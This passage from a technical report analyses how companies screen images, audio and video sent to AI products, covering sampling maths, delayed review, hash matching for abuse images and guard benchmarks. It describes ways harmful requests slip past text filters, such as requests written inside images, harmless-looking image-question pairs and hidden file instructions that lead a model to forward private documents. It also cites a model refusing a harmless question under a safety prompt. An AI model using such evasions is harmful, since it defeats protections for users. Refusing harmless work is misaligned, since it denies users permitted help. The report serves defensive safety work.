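| Voice, GPT-Realtime-2, high setting | None | 2.33 s | 2.33 s |
| Chat, photo judged alone | 5 s | 0.8 s | 5.8 s |
| Analysis of a long document | None | 10 s | 10 s |
| Image generation from a photo | None | 20 s | 20 s |

The fast guards, including SafeVision, KidsNanny and ResponseGuard, took less than 0.2 seconds per image, so they meet every latency budget in the table that involves checking an image. For photos in chat, the claim therefore holds only if the company uses a slow guard. ShieldGemma 2 took 1.1 seconds on a consumer graphics card, which is too slow to check a photo together with its question but fast enough to check the photo on upload.

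In products that already take many seconds, users would hardly notice even a check that ran first. A 1-second guard would lengthen a 20-second image generation by 5 percent. At one second a page, checking a 20-page scan one page after another would take 20 seconds. Checking all the pages at once takes as long as the slowest page, and with 20 pages there is a 64 percent chance that at least one page's check is among the slowest 5 percent. If the whole document takes ten seconds to analyse, that check would have to be very slow to delay the answer. When a company processes files overnight, no user is waiting for the result.

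The claim is strongest for fast voice conversation. A check that needs the whole utterance and takes more than a second will spoil a product like Gemini 4 Live, and a reasoning guard that takes ten seconds is too slow for any live conversation. The claim also holds for checking every frame of a 30-frame video with a large guard, though the obstacle there is the cost of running 30 copies of the guard.

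Even in these products, latency rules out only checks that must finish before the reply starts. The company can still run a check while the model replies and stop the reply partway. This works well for long instructions, where the first few words do little harm, but badly when a single sentence could hurt someone or when the model acts on the request immediately.

Text checks do not have a latency advantage in voice products either, because they have to wait for a transcript unless the product already transcribes speech for a text model. Protect, which does not need a transcript, was much faster than AudioGuard, which does. They were tested on different hardware and recordings, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a company that needs to check speech quickly should test an audio guard before assuming that text is faster.

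## Checking only a sample, checking later and matching known images

A company that can't afford to check every image or recording before the answer goes out can check a random sample or focus on the inputs most likely to be harmful. At the earlier price of $396 per million images, checking a random 10 percent costs about $40 per million images uploaded, and checking 1 percent costs about $4. The company can also check stored inputs after the user has the answer.

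### Random samples

Let $s$ be the sampling rate and $r$ the guard's recall. The company catches a harmful input only if the input is sampled and the guard flags it, which happens with probability $sr$. With a 10 percent sample and 60 percent recall, this probability is 6 percent.

The odds are better against someone who keeps trying. Each harmful input gets through with probability $1 - sr$. If the inputs are independent, all $k$ of them get through with probability $(1 - sr)^k$, so the chance of catching at least one is

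$$P = 1 - (1 - sr)^k$$

With 60 percent recall, this gives:

| Harmful inputs from one user | 1% sample | 10% sample | Every input checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 6% | 60% |
| 10 | 6% | 46% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The chance of catching someone reaches 95 percent after they send about $3/(sr)$ harmful inputs, which is 50 for the 10 percent sample and 500 for the 1 percent sample.

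Sampling therefore works best for harms that take many attempts. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a non-expert who wants to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. A 10 percent sample would probably catch such a person, but the first flag would come, on average, only at the 17th harmful input. Anthropic also acknowledges that someone might get a useful plan in a short exchange and then carry it out without the model. Sampling would probably miss that person, and it offers little protection against any harm that a single answer can cause.

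Staged screening usually gives better value than random sampling. The cascade in the earlier example cost about $42 per million images, nearly the same as a 10 percent sample, and its first stage ran on every image. If that stage forwarded nearly all the harmful images to a guard with 60 percent recall, the cascade would catch close to 60 percent of them, compared with about 6 percent for the sample using the same guard. A random sample makes more sense when there is no cheap first check for the type of harm being screened.

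The formula also assumes that the company knows which inputs come from the same person. OpenAI advises developers to link every upload to a user and to send a stable identifier for that user with each request. Someone who spreads 50 harmful photos over 50 accounts is just as likely to be flagged as someone who uses one account, but a ban then removes only one of the accounts.

False alarms add up in the same way. If the guard wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless photos and the company checks a 10 percent sample, a user who sends 50 harmless photos has a 22 percent chance of at least one flag, so a single flag is poor grounds for a ban. Waiting for three flags cuts that user's chance of a ban to 0.2 percent, but it also cuts the chance of catching someone who sends 50 harmful photos from 95 to 58 percent. It is better to start checking everything from an account after its first flag.

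### When a larger sample doesn't help

It is a strong assumption that a guard's errors are independent. A guard that misses one photo of a handwritten page may well miss the next 49, and then a larger sample only adds more photos that the guard can't classify correctly.

Take two guards that both have 60 percent recall on average. The first has a 60 percent chance of catching any harmful image. The second catches every harmful image from 60 percent of harmful users and none from the other 40 percent, because those users send a kind of image that it doesn't recognise. For users who send 50 harmful images each, the share caught is:

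| Sampling rate | Guard with even recall | Guard with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 24% |
| 10% | 95% | 60% |
| 100% | over 99.9% | 60% |

At a 1 percent sampling rate, the two guards look almost the same. Beyond 10 percent, the company gains almost nothing from more checks with the second guard and should spend the money on a different guard. Real guards fall between the two. If recall varies between users, the simple formula overstates the share of users the company will catch, so its result is best read as an upper limit.

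A guard can miss a whole category of harmful images, as NudeNet did when it scored zero on those that weren't sexual. To find such a blind spot, a company needs people to label some of the sampled images that the guard passed. Counting flags won't reveal it, since the guard doesn't flag those images.

The chance of catching a user also depends on whether the company samples photos, conversations or accounts. Suppose the user sends the 50 harmful photos ten at a time, in five conversations. A company that samples 10 percent of conversations and checks every photo in them has a 41 percent chance of catching the user, compared with 95 percent if it samples 10 percent of photos individually. If it samples 10 percent of accounts and checks everything they send, the chance is at most 10 percent. The guard needs the surrounding messages to judge a photo together with a question, which it gets when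 whole conversations are sampled, so a company that samples photos individually should send those messages too.

### Weighting the sample by risk

Suppose 5 percent of a product's traffic comes from new accounts, accounts with earlier flags and file types that the text filter can't read, and that this traffic contains half of all harmful inputs. These numbers are invented, but some concentration of this kind is likely. With a budget for checking 10 percent of traffic, the company could check all of the risky group and spend the rest of the budget on about 5 percent of everything else:

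| | Random 10% sample | Weighted sample, same budget |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful inputs caught | 6% | 32% |
| Chance of catching one harmful input from the risky group | 6% | 60% |
| Chance of catching a user outside the group who sends 50 | 95% | 80% |

The weighted sample catches five times as many harmful inputs for the same money. But it gives less protection against people who don't look risky, including anyone who has worked out the company's warning signs and uses an old account with a clean record. The sampling rate outside the risky group should therefore never be zero.

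AI developers already vary other safeguards by account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes comparing an account's activity with typical usage to find suspicious spikes. It also describes an option to disable Claude's computer-use tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. A company could use the same signals to set each account's sampling rate.

A weighted sample misstates how common harm is unless the company corrects for the weights. Suppose 1,000 of a million inputs are harmful, divided as above. The company checks 50,000 inputs from the risky group, which contain 500 harmful ones, and 50,000 of the other 950,000, which contain about 26. Even if the guard makes no mistakes, the raw rate is 526 in 100,000, about five times the true rate. To correct this, the company must count each of the 26 cases 19 times, because each input checked outside the risky group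 stands for 19 inputs there.

### Sampling frames from video

A video guard usually samples within each file as well, by checking a frame every $d$ seconds. Suppose a harmful segment lasts $L$ seconds and begins at a random point between two checks. The next check is equally likely to come at any moment in the following $d$ seconds, and it lands on the segment if it comes within $L$. So the chance that at least one checked frame shows the segment is

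$$P_{\text{hit}} = \min\left(1, \frac{L}{d}\right)$$

| Time between checked frames | Half-second segment | 3-second segment | 30-second segment | Cost per million minutes of video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 50% | 100% | 100% | $16,200 |
| 5 s | 10% | 60% | 100% | $3,240 |
| 10 s | 5% | 30% | 100% | $1,620 |

The costs use the earlier figure of $270 per million images, without the policy. The company can randomize the timing by starting each video's schedule at a random moment.

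Many systems instead check a fixed number of frames per file, which makes coverage worse as videos get longer. Zhu and colleagues used 16 frames per clip. Spread evenly over a one-minute video, 16 frames are 3.75 seconds apart, so at least one always falls within a five-second segment. Over a ten-minute video, they are 37.5 seconds apart, and the chance that one falls within the segment drops to 13 percent.

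The guard still has to recognise what the frame shows. For a segment shorter than $d$, the chance of catching it is $rL/d$. A longer segment appears in several frames, but these tend to look alike, so a guard that misses the first will often miss the others. Checking more often helps catch brief segments, but it helps much less with kinds of content the guard tends to miss.

As with photos, the company is more likely to catch a user who uploads harmful videos repeatedly. If someone uploads 20 videos, each with a two-second harmful segment, and a guard with 60 percent recall checks one frame every ten seconds, the guard has a 12 percent chance of flagging each video and a 92 percent chance of flagging at least one.

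### Delayed review

A delayed review can use a larger guard, wait for cheap computing capacity, and consider the whole conversation, but harmful inputs get through in the meantime. Against persistent users, delayed checks on every input can still do more good than blocking checks on a small sample. Suppose a user sends five harmful photos a day and the company checks every photo overnight, with 60 percent recall. On average, the guard flags about the second one, and the user can send up to five more before anyone acts, so roughly seven get through. A blocking check with the same recall on a 10 percent sample lets through about 16 before it catches one, though it costs a tenth as much.

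Anthropic has changed its view of delayed review, at least for chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025 it described "offline monitoring" as a complement to the classifiers that block such material in real time. Anthropic could use it to learn which jailbreaks people were using or to measure how often they discovered new ones. It argued that these monitors could outperform the real-time classifiers because they had no comparable limits on latency and computation.

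Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) quotes this argument and then says the company has "de-emphasized" the measure because it wasn't "actionable enough to prioritize". Anthropic didn't withdraw the claim about accuracy, and it published no figures on what the monitors had found. The claim is compatible with the decision, since a more accurate flag is of little use if nobody can do much with it.

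Lateness alone doesn't seem to explain the change. Anthropic's threat model involves weeks or months of work, and in 2025 the company said it could often fix a vulnerability in its classifiers within one to ten days. A fix that quick would still interrupt most such projects.

Two other explanations seem more plausible. One is that real cases are rare. If one conversation in a million were a serious attempt and the monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would review about a thousand false alarms for each real attempt. The other is that Anthropic has more direct ways to learn about jailbreaks. It pays outside researchers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, up from $26,000 in May 2025, and more than 100 of them are active in an average month. Contractors also search criminal forums for jailbreaks. A researcher who reports a jailbreak has already shown that it works, while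 a flagged conversation may be harmless, such as a student asking for help with chemistry homework.

Despite this experience, delayed review is worth considering for harms that only a series of inputs reveals. One photo of a passport is ordinary, but photos of 50 different people's passports in a week suggest identity fraud, and a guard that judges each photo separately will pass them all. For computer use and possible cyberattacks, Anthropic has described a method called hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries to find problems across the account. OpenAI also runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations.

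A flag from a later check is more useful if it changes how the model handles the user's next requests. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, according to the model's system card. It also tested the model with "safety context", a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations. With a mechanism like this, an overnight check on a user's photos could affect how the model responds to that user's first message the next morning, without a ban or a human decision.

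### Matching known abuse images

Sampling makes little sense for child sexual abuse material, because even one image involves a serious crime and a company can afford to compare every upload with a list of known images.

An ordinary file hash changes completely if one pixel changes. A perceptual hash changes only a little, because it records the broad pattern of light and dark. Meta's PDQ, for example, turns an image into 256 bits. To compare two images with hashes $x$ and $y$, software counts the bits that differ:

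$$D(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{256} |x_i - y_i|$$

The hashes of two unrelated images differ in about 128 bits. If the number of differing bits, $D$, is below a threshold, commonly around 31, the software treats the images as versions of the same image. This takes very little time on an ordinary processor and doesn't require a language model.

A company needs both matching software and a list of hashes, and OpenAI warns that not every service provides both. PDQ and Microsoft's PhotoDNA are matching technologies. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, maintain lists. Small companies can often get help at little or no cost. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, offers eligible companies PhotoDNA sublicences through a free programme, and the foundation offers eligible small businesses a matching service that takes little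 technical expertise to set up.

Hash matching is an extreme case of the blind spot described above, because its recall is high for images on the list and zero for all others. It can still catch most people who upload large collections. If one in ten of a user's images is on the list, 50 uploads give a 99.5 percent chance of at least one match. Someone who photographs new abuse, or generates new images with AI, may never upload a listed image. NCMEC has a list for AI-generated material, but it too can include only images that someone has already found.

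Anthropic's hash matching now finds much more than it used to. *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments* (2025) puts the number of images detected and reported between April 15, 2024 and March 31, 2025 at 859. From January to June 2026, the latest period Anthropic has reported, hash matching accounted for 12,614 reports to NCMEC. That is nearly 30 times as many per day, though the first figure counts images and the second counts reports. More users, more photo uploads, longer lists of known images and more abuse could all have contributed, and the totals don't show how much each did.

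#### Classifiers for new images

In May 2025, Anthropic was still looking for an adequate tool to detect new abuse images. By the first half of 2026 it had a classifier, which accounted for 13 percent of its reports. Hash matching alone would probably have missed most of those. OpenAI uses a classifier from Thorn for the same purpose on uploads to its products.

Because abuse images are rare among uploads, many flags will probably be false alarms, and a wrong report could lead the police to investigate an innocent person. So someone has to review the flags. Google's Content Safety API, one of the tools OpenAI recommends to developers, assigns each image a priority for review, so reviewers can start with the most likely cases.

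Anthropic's hash matching doesn't extend to cloud hosts, but Google Cloud runs its own classifier for suspected abuse material on requests to all the Anthropic models it hosts, in every supported region (*Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*). The classifier examines only images in the request, not the model's output, and blocks the request if it detects such material. Google Cloud doesn't say whether the classifier checks the page images of a PDF.

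A blocked request returns HTTP status 200, the code for success, so a program that checks only the status will treat the request as answered. The program has to look for a field called `blockReason`. Google Cloud's two examples spell that field's value differently, so testing whether the field exists is safer than comparing its text.

OpenAI also offers developers a classifier for abuse images, but only to organisations it has approved, so other companies need another supplier. OpenAI says approved organisations must send each image to the classifier in a separate request, because the scores that come with a model's answer don't include the classifier's. It also tells developers never to submit known abuse material, and not to send suspected material to its general moderation model. An approved company should therefore run hash matching first and send the classifier only images that matched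 nothing.

### What a random sample can measure

Even a sample too small to catch many of the people sending harmful images can show how common those images are. If reviewers label 3,000 random images and find nothing harmful, the true rate is probably below 3 in 3,000, or 0.1 percent. If a guard with 60 percent recall does the labelling instead, that limit rises to about 0.17 percent. A company that has never checked its image traffic can make this estimate in a few days.

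OpenAI makes such measurements for its models, but has left images out. To predict how often GPT-5.6 Sol would give unsafe answers, OpenAI uniformly sampled past ChatGPT conversations, excluding all multimodal ones, from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It had the new model rewrite the last answer in each conversation and labelled the results automatically. The forecast for harassment, for example, was about 8.6 violations per 100,000 turns.

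The forecast therefore can't show whether photos lead to unsafe answers more often than text does. If a fifth of turns involved images, and unsafe answers were three times as common in those turns as in text-only ones, the overall rate would be 40 percent higher than the forecast for text.

OpenAI gives no reason for the exclusion, and cost is probably not the obstacle. Measuring a rate of 8.6 in 100,000 to within about 20 percent takes roughly 25 cases, or 290,000 turns. Processing that many photos with the served model would cost about $2,900 at one cent per photo, plus the cost of the answers. Labelling them at Llama Guard 4's price would cost about $115. Accuracy could be a bigger problem. A labeller that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce 10 false cases per 100,000, which is more than the harassment estimate. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise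 for rare behaviour.

OpenAI's next few publications didn't extend the forecast to images. The main safety tests in its GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, include no forecast of disallowed content in ChatGPT traffic, for text or images. The card's simulation of real use covers 54,218 internal coding tasks and looks for misaligned actions by the model. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, both from October 2026, also list no content forecast among their model safety tests. All three documents include image tests, but the Astra card's use a set of disallowed requests, which can show how the model handles a harmful photo but not how often users send one.

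## The case for screening only text, premise by premise

How often users send harmful images is one of the numbers a company needs to decide whether to check images at all. A company should add a check when the harm it newly prevents exceeds what it costs:

$$S \times h > C + D + F$$

Here $S$ is the number of harmful inputs the check would newly stop, $h$ the average harm each would have done, $C$ the cost of computation, $D$ the cost of the delay and $F$ the harm from false alarms, all measured over the same period. Suppose that for every million photos, a check costs $400 to run, delays nobody, causes $150 of harm through false alarms and stops 20 harmful requests that would otherwise have succeeded. The check is worth running if the average harm it prevents exceeds $27.50. Few companies can price harm precisely, but most can tell whether a particular harm is worse than losing $27.50.

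A harmful photo counts towards $S$ only if no other safeguard would have prevented the harm. The case for screening only text is mainly an argument that $S$ is close to zero.

### The argument at its best

Almost everyone who wants something harmful types the request. If a picture comes with it, the text usually reveals the purpose, and the text filter catches it. If the filter misses the request, the model often refuses. If the model answers anyway, the answer is text, so an output filter can still block it.

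Suppose users send 100 harmful photos a day. The text filter catches 80 percent of the requests that come with them, the model refuses 95 percent of the rest, and the output filter catches 80 percent of what remains. One harmful answer then gets through every five days. An image guard with 41 percent recall, Llama Guard 4's launch figure for single images, would stop one of these answers about every 12 days, but it would cost money and obstruct harmless users every day.

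This argument is right for some products, but the calculation assumes that the three safeguards fail independently. If the photos that get past the text filter also tend to get past the model, far more than one in 500 will get past all three.

### Premise 1: few harmful requests arrive in other modalities

Public figures on this are scarce, and OpenAI's forecast of unsafe answers leaves out conversations with images. The best public counts concern child sexual abuse material, and they partly reflect how hard companies look for it. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from ROOST, a group that offers free safety software, makes this point about figures from child-safety hotlines, where a small group of companies files the overwhelming majority of reports and thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. Low or absent reporting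 does not show that those providers have no abuse images on their services.

The premise can also become false because a company relies on it. Suppose people type 1,000 harmful requests a day and the text filter blocks 800. If people resend one in ten of the blocked requests as a photo, the company receives 80 more harmful images a day, nearly double the 100 in the example above. The company would not see this increase, only that its text filter was working well.

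A company can test the premise on its own traffic. To show that fewer than one image in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to label about 30,000 random images and find no harmful ones. At 30 seconds an image and $20 an hour, that takes 250 hours and costs $5,000. A large company can afford this, but it has to repeat the test from time to time because users' habits can change.

The premise is most plausible where the company knows its users and expects one kind of file, such as an expenses app where employees submit photos of receipts under their own names. It is false for a voice assistant, because every request arrives as sound and a company that screens only text is screening a transcript.

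### Premise 2: the accompanying text reveals the intent

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, gave three guards the same 100 harmful requests in two forms. In the first, the request was typed text. In the second, the same words were plainly written in an image, and the only typed text was a neutral sentence asking for an answer to the question in the image.

| Guard | Accepts images | Blocked when typed | Blocked when in a picture |
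|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | No | 100 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | No | 81 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | Yes | 99 | 99 |

The two text-only guards blocked nothing because they never received the pictures. They also let through all 200 harmless requests that Zhang, Guan and colleagues sent as pictures, so a company that tested them only for false alarms would have found no errors.

Text recognition can close this gap because the harm is in words, but it doesn't help if the picture has none. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) describes training data in which the image and the question are each harmless alone but express a harmful intent together. In one example, the user asks for encouragement to go to "a new world", which could mean a trip, but attaches a photo of someone looking down from the edge of a high roof.

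The AI model that writes these questions is instructed to make them look innocent to anyone who reads only the text. A text filter therefore fails on them by design, just as no text-only rule could pass the balanced test by Zhang, Qiu and colleagues. The data show that such requests are possible but not that they are common.

Many ordinary requests, such as "make the background brighter", also give no indication of whether the image is harmful. The premise holds better when users have to explain at length what they want done with the image, as in a tool for writing insurance claims.

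### Premise 3: the served model refuses harmful images itself

The best evidence for this premise comes from OpenAI, which tested the GPT-5.6 models on disallowed requests that combine text and an image. A score is the share of requests to which the model gave no unsafe answer:

| Category | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Extremism | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.966 |
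| Self-harm | 0.989 | 0.986 | 0.990 |
| Erotic content | 0.986 | 0.991 | 0.986 |

Even the lowest score means only 34 unsafe answers per 1,000 harmful requests, before any filter is applied. GPT-6 Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI, and its slightly lower score on hate could be due to chance.

That is strong support for these four harms, but the image tests may be too easy. OpenAI introduced harder text tests, based on difficult conversations from real traffic, because its models were scoring close to the maximum on the older ones. It still uses the image tests it introduced with ChatGPT agent. Sol scored 0.945 for self-harm and 0.948 for sexual content on the harder text tests, below its image scores in the matching categories.

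The image tests also leave out gore, on which Sol scored 0.708 and Luna 0.585 in the text tests, as well as criminal advice, attack planning and sexual content involving minors. OpenAI's image tests of some earlier models did cover criminal advice and attack planning. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists gpt-5-thinking at 98.8 percent on illicit content and 100 percent on attack planning. GPT-5.6 may well score as high, but a company worried about photographed requests for criminal advice can't confirm that from these results.

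#### Results don't carry over between harms or models

*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) found that image-editing systems' responses to a picture depended heavily on the type of harm. In the sexual category, OpenAI's system allowed 60.4 percent of safe images and 14.8 percent of unsafe ones. For hate, it allowed 65.9 percent of safe images and 68.1 percent of unsafe ones, so hateful content made no visible difference. The paper suggests that developers have had over a decade to improve nudity classifiers, while hate depends more on context. These results don't contradict the 0.999 for hate above, because an image editor is a different product and may receive a hateful picture with a neutral instruction.

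Safety on image inputs also varies by model. In XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, GPT-5.2 gave safe answers on 92.14 percent of tests with images, while Grok 4.1 Fast and Doubao 1.8 did much worse. The models did well when an image and a question were harmful only in combination, which gives this premise some support in cases where a text filter would find nothing harmful in the question. They did worse on memes whose harm depends on cultural knowledge, scoring as low as 44 percent.

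Zhang, Guan and colleagues found a larger gap between two open models. When harmful requests arrived as pictures and no guard was running, Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers to 6 percent of them and Pixtral-12B to 60 percent. With a text-only guard, Pixtral-12B's rate was 59 or 61 percent, depending on the guard. The guard that accepts images cut the rate to 2 percent.

These figures change the opening calculation. The text filter now catches none of the requests, so 6 or 60 of every 100 produce a harmful answer. An output filter with 80 percent recall reduces that to about 1 or 12 in every 100, compared with the argument's original figure of 1 in 500.

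#### Who refused?

A company testing its system can easily credit the guard for refusals that came from the model. On a third model, InternVL3-8B, a system with a text-only guard refused 91 of 100 requests sent as pictures, and a system with the image-capable guard refused all 100. The model itself produced all 91 of the text-only system's refusals. A company that missed this might later switch to a model like Pixtral and lose most of its protection.

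*0%, 45%, or 99%* reports what share of a system's refusals came from one text-only guard. The share was zero when the request was in a picture and 41 to 45 percent when it arrived as disguised text. It rose to 99 percent when the evaluators gave the guard the plain request behind the disguise, which no guard in a real product would receive. A company can measure this share at no extra cost by counting the guard's blocks separately from the model's own refusals, since each block replaces the model's answer with a fixed message.

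#### Telling the model to be careful

A deployer whose model answers too freely can add safety instructions to every request. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) tested simple instructions of this kind on three open reasoning models, with 100 samples from FigStep, the test that presents harmful requests as pictures of text. The table shows how often the requests succeeded despite the instructions:

| Model | Request as text | Request in an image |
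|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 2.0% | 21.0% |
| R1-OneVision | 25.3% | 39.2% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 0.0% | 51.5% |

With the instructions, LLaVA-CoT handled every text request safely but failed on half the images. Anyone who tested only typed requests would have picked it as the best of the three.

Safety instructions can also make a model refuse harmless questions. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) gives examples from Phi-3-vision, a small Microsoft model. The model normally answered "Brown" when asked the colour of a bench, but under a safety-focused prompt it said it couldn't assist. These selected examples don't show how often this happens, but they do show that relying on the model instead of a guard doesn't necessarily avoid false alarms.

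### Premise 4: output screening will catch what matters

This premise has a sound basis. If someone photographs a request for dangerous instructions, the harm comes from the instructions in the answer, which a text filter can check. A guard that examines only the request often has to guess what the user wants, and Zhang, Guan and colleagues cite an argument that such guessing is the root cause of guards' excessive refusals. If a company can run only one check on requests for instructions, it should probably check the answer.

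Other harms don't appear in the model's answer. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that possessing child abuse images is a crime in most places, and that each viewing harms the child again. If a user uploads one and the model refuses to describe it, the output filter passes the refusal because the text is harmless. The company now holds an illegal image and won't know it unless it checks uploads or logs the reason for refusals.

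The answer can also be harmful only because of what the photo shows. "Serve it warm, with rice" is bad advice if the food in the photo is spoiled. "Go for it, you deserve a fresh start" is a kind reply to someone with a suitcase, but it could be harmful with a different photo. An output filter that reads only text misses these answers because, like the input filter, it doesn't receive the photo, so the two filters don't fail independently. To catch them, the company has to give the output guard the photo too, which means paying for an image check anyway.

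When a file contains hidden instructions, the harm may be in what the model does. A model that follows them might forward a private document and still give the user a good summary of the file. Checking the summary would miss the forwarding, which a check on the model's actions can catch.

Finally, some products don't answer in text. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a safety model checks all the text and images that go into the company's image generator, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. In tests reported in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, the safeguards on one version of the successor blocked an unsafe picture in 89.1 percent of sexual test cases, and the product showed an unsafe picture in 0.52 percent. Those figures cover all the safeguards together, so they don't measure what the output check would achieve alone.

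### Premise 5: image guards raise too many false alarms

On the numbers for a typical guard, this is the best of the six premises. Suppose a product receives a million images a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. Llama Guard 4's 41 percent recall and 9 percent false positive rate, which are probably optimistic for prompts, then give:

$$\text{caught} = 100 \times 0.41 = 41$$

$$\text{false alarms} = 999{,}900 \times 0.09 \approx 90{,}000$$

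Only one flag in about 2,200 is correct. If reviewers spend 30 seconds on each false alarm, they need 750 hours a day, which costs $15,000 at $20 an hour, or about $366 for each harmful image caught. Hardly any company would accept that cost, or the alternative of blocking flagged images without review, which would reject about 90,000 harmless images a day.

A test set can hide this problem. The share of flags that are correct, the guard's precision, depends on the share of inputs that are harmful, $p$, as well as on recall $r$ and the false positive rate $f$:

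$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)f}$$

The same guard has a precision of 82 percent on a test in which half the images are harmful, but 0.05 percent on the traffic above.

#### A stricter threshold or a second check

The 9 percent depends on the threshold. Suppose, with invented rates, that a stricter threshold cuts the false positive rate to 0.1 percent and recall to 20 percent, or that the company keeps the threshold and sends every flagged image to a second check, which confirms 90 percent of the harmful ones and clears most of the harmless ones.

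| Arrangement | Harmful images caught | False alarms | Correct flags | Daily cost of reviewing false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check, launch figures | 41 | 90,000 | 1 in 2,200 | $15,000 |
| One check, stricter threshold | 20 | 1,000 | 1 in 51 | $167 |
| Second check clears 90% of false alarms | 37 | 9,000 | 1 in 244 | $1,500 |
| Second check clears 99% of false alarms | 37 | 900 | 1 in 25 | $150 |

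The stricter threshold catches half as many harmful images and raises 99 percent fewer false alarms. The decision rule applies to this choice too. Going back to the looser threshold would catch 21 more harmful images but raise 89,000 more false alarms, which comes to about $700 in review costs for each extra catch. That might be worth paying to catch evidence of a planned attack, but not to catch an insulting meme.

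The second check looks even better, and at $396 per million images it would cost about $36 a day to run on the 90,000 flagged images. But the 99 percent figure is doubtful, because if one guard wrongly flags a harmless photo, another is more likely than usual to flag it too. A company should therefore measure the second check on images that the first one flagged, not on random ones. Neither arrangement catches any of the 59 harmful images that the first check missed.

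#### False alarms in practice

A specialised image guard can do far better than these figures suggest. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse images. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48 percent fewer user-uploaded images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. At fal, an early tester, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material.

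If one image in 10,000 were harmful, a guard that caught half of the harmful images with 72 percent precision would raise about 19 false alarms per million images, compared with 90,000 for the guard above. The comparison is generous, because fal's traffic may contain more abuse than this assumes and its figure covers only high-confidence flags. Another early tester, invideo AI, banned users in only one in four flagged cases. Still, most of fal's high-confidence flags were correct even though harmful images are rare in real traffic, so rarity alone doesn't make image screening impractical.

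The classifier's misses are less evenly spread across racial groups. Rodriguez and colleagues report that its main signal caught about 61.3 percent of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups reported. A stricter threshold would further lower recall for the group it already protects least, so a company that raises the threshold to avoid false alarms should check which groups the extra misses affect. Few buyers have been able to do that. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, there are fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images, and OpenAI was the first to publish detailed results for one.

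Text guards raise false alarms too. The results of Zhang, Guan and colleagues imply that WildGuard blocked about 13 percent of ordinary harmless requests sent as text, while Llama Guard 3 blocked about 1 percent. The guard that accepts images distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones about equally well whether they arrived as text or as images. If a company already accepts false alarms from its text filter, their mere presence in an image guard is not a good enough reason to reject it.

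### Premise 6: the price is too high

This premise is weak for images. OpenAI's moderation model is free and accepts images of up to 20 MB, so $C$ in the decision rule is close to zero for the harms it covers. Rate limits apply, and a company with very heavy traffic may have to pay for another guard. At the price given earlier, $396 per million images, that guard would still cost far less than the $15,000 of human review in the example above. If a company finds image screening expensive, false alarms are probably the reason.

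The free model doesn't check for every harm in images, and there is little public evidence on how accurately it screens them. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives accuracy figures only for text. These date from the model's launch in 2024 and range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. A company that relies on the model to screen photos has to measure its accuracy on them itself.

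However, a company can start by logging the scores for a few weeks without blocking anything, which fits OpenAI's advice to treat them as signals, not as automatic decisions to block. Logging doesn't make users wait or cause false refusals, and it gives the company its first evidence on premise 1, at least for the six categories that the model checks in images.

The free model is not adequate for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* states that it "isn't a substitute for dedicated CSAM detection". OpenAI's specialised classifier is also free, but to be approved, an organisation must be able to review flagged images and report them to the authorities. ROOST offers free software, Coop, for both tasks, but the company still has to pay and look after the people who review the images.

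The premise is stronger for sound and video. OpenAI's free model doesn't classify audio, and live transcription at $17,000 per million minutes would be a large expense for a service that doesn't charge its users. But a product that already transcribes speech can send the transcript to a free text check without paying more. For video, the price depends on how many frames the company checks.

### Which premises hold for which products

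| Product | Premises that hold | Premises that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expenses app for a company's own staff | Few images are harmful; the output, a date and an amount, is easy to check | The text reveals the intent, since there may be no text |
| Public chat app on a model with strong image results | The model refuses most hateful, extremist, self-harm and erotic requests; the output filter catches written instructions | The text reveals the intent; output screening covers illegal images; the price is too high |
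| Public chat app on a model that refuses little | The output filter catches written instructions | The text reveals the intent; the model refuses |
| Voice assistant without a transcript | The price can be too high | Few harmful requests arrive as sound |
| Image editor | None reliably | The text reveals the intent; the model refuses, at least for hate; a text filter can check the output |
| Assistant that reads files and acts on them | The price can matter for long documents | Checking the written answer catches the harm |

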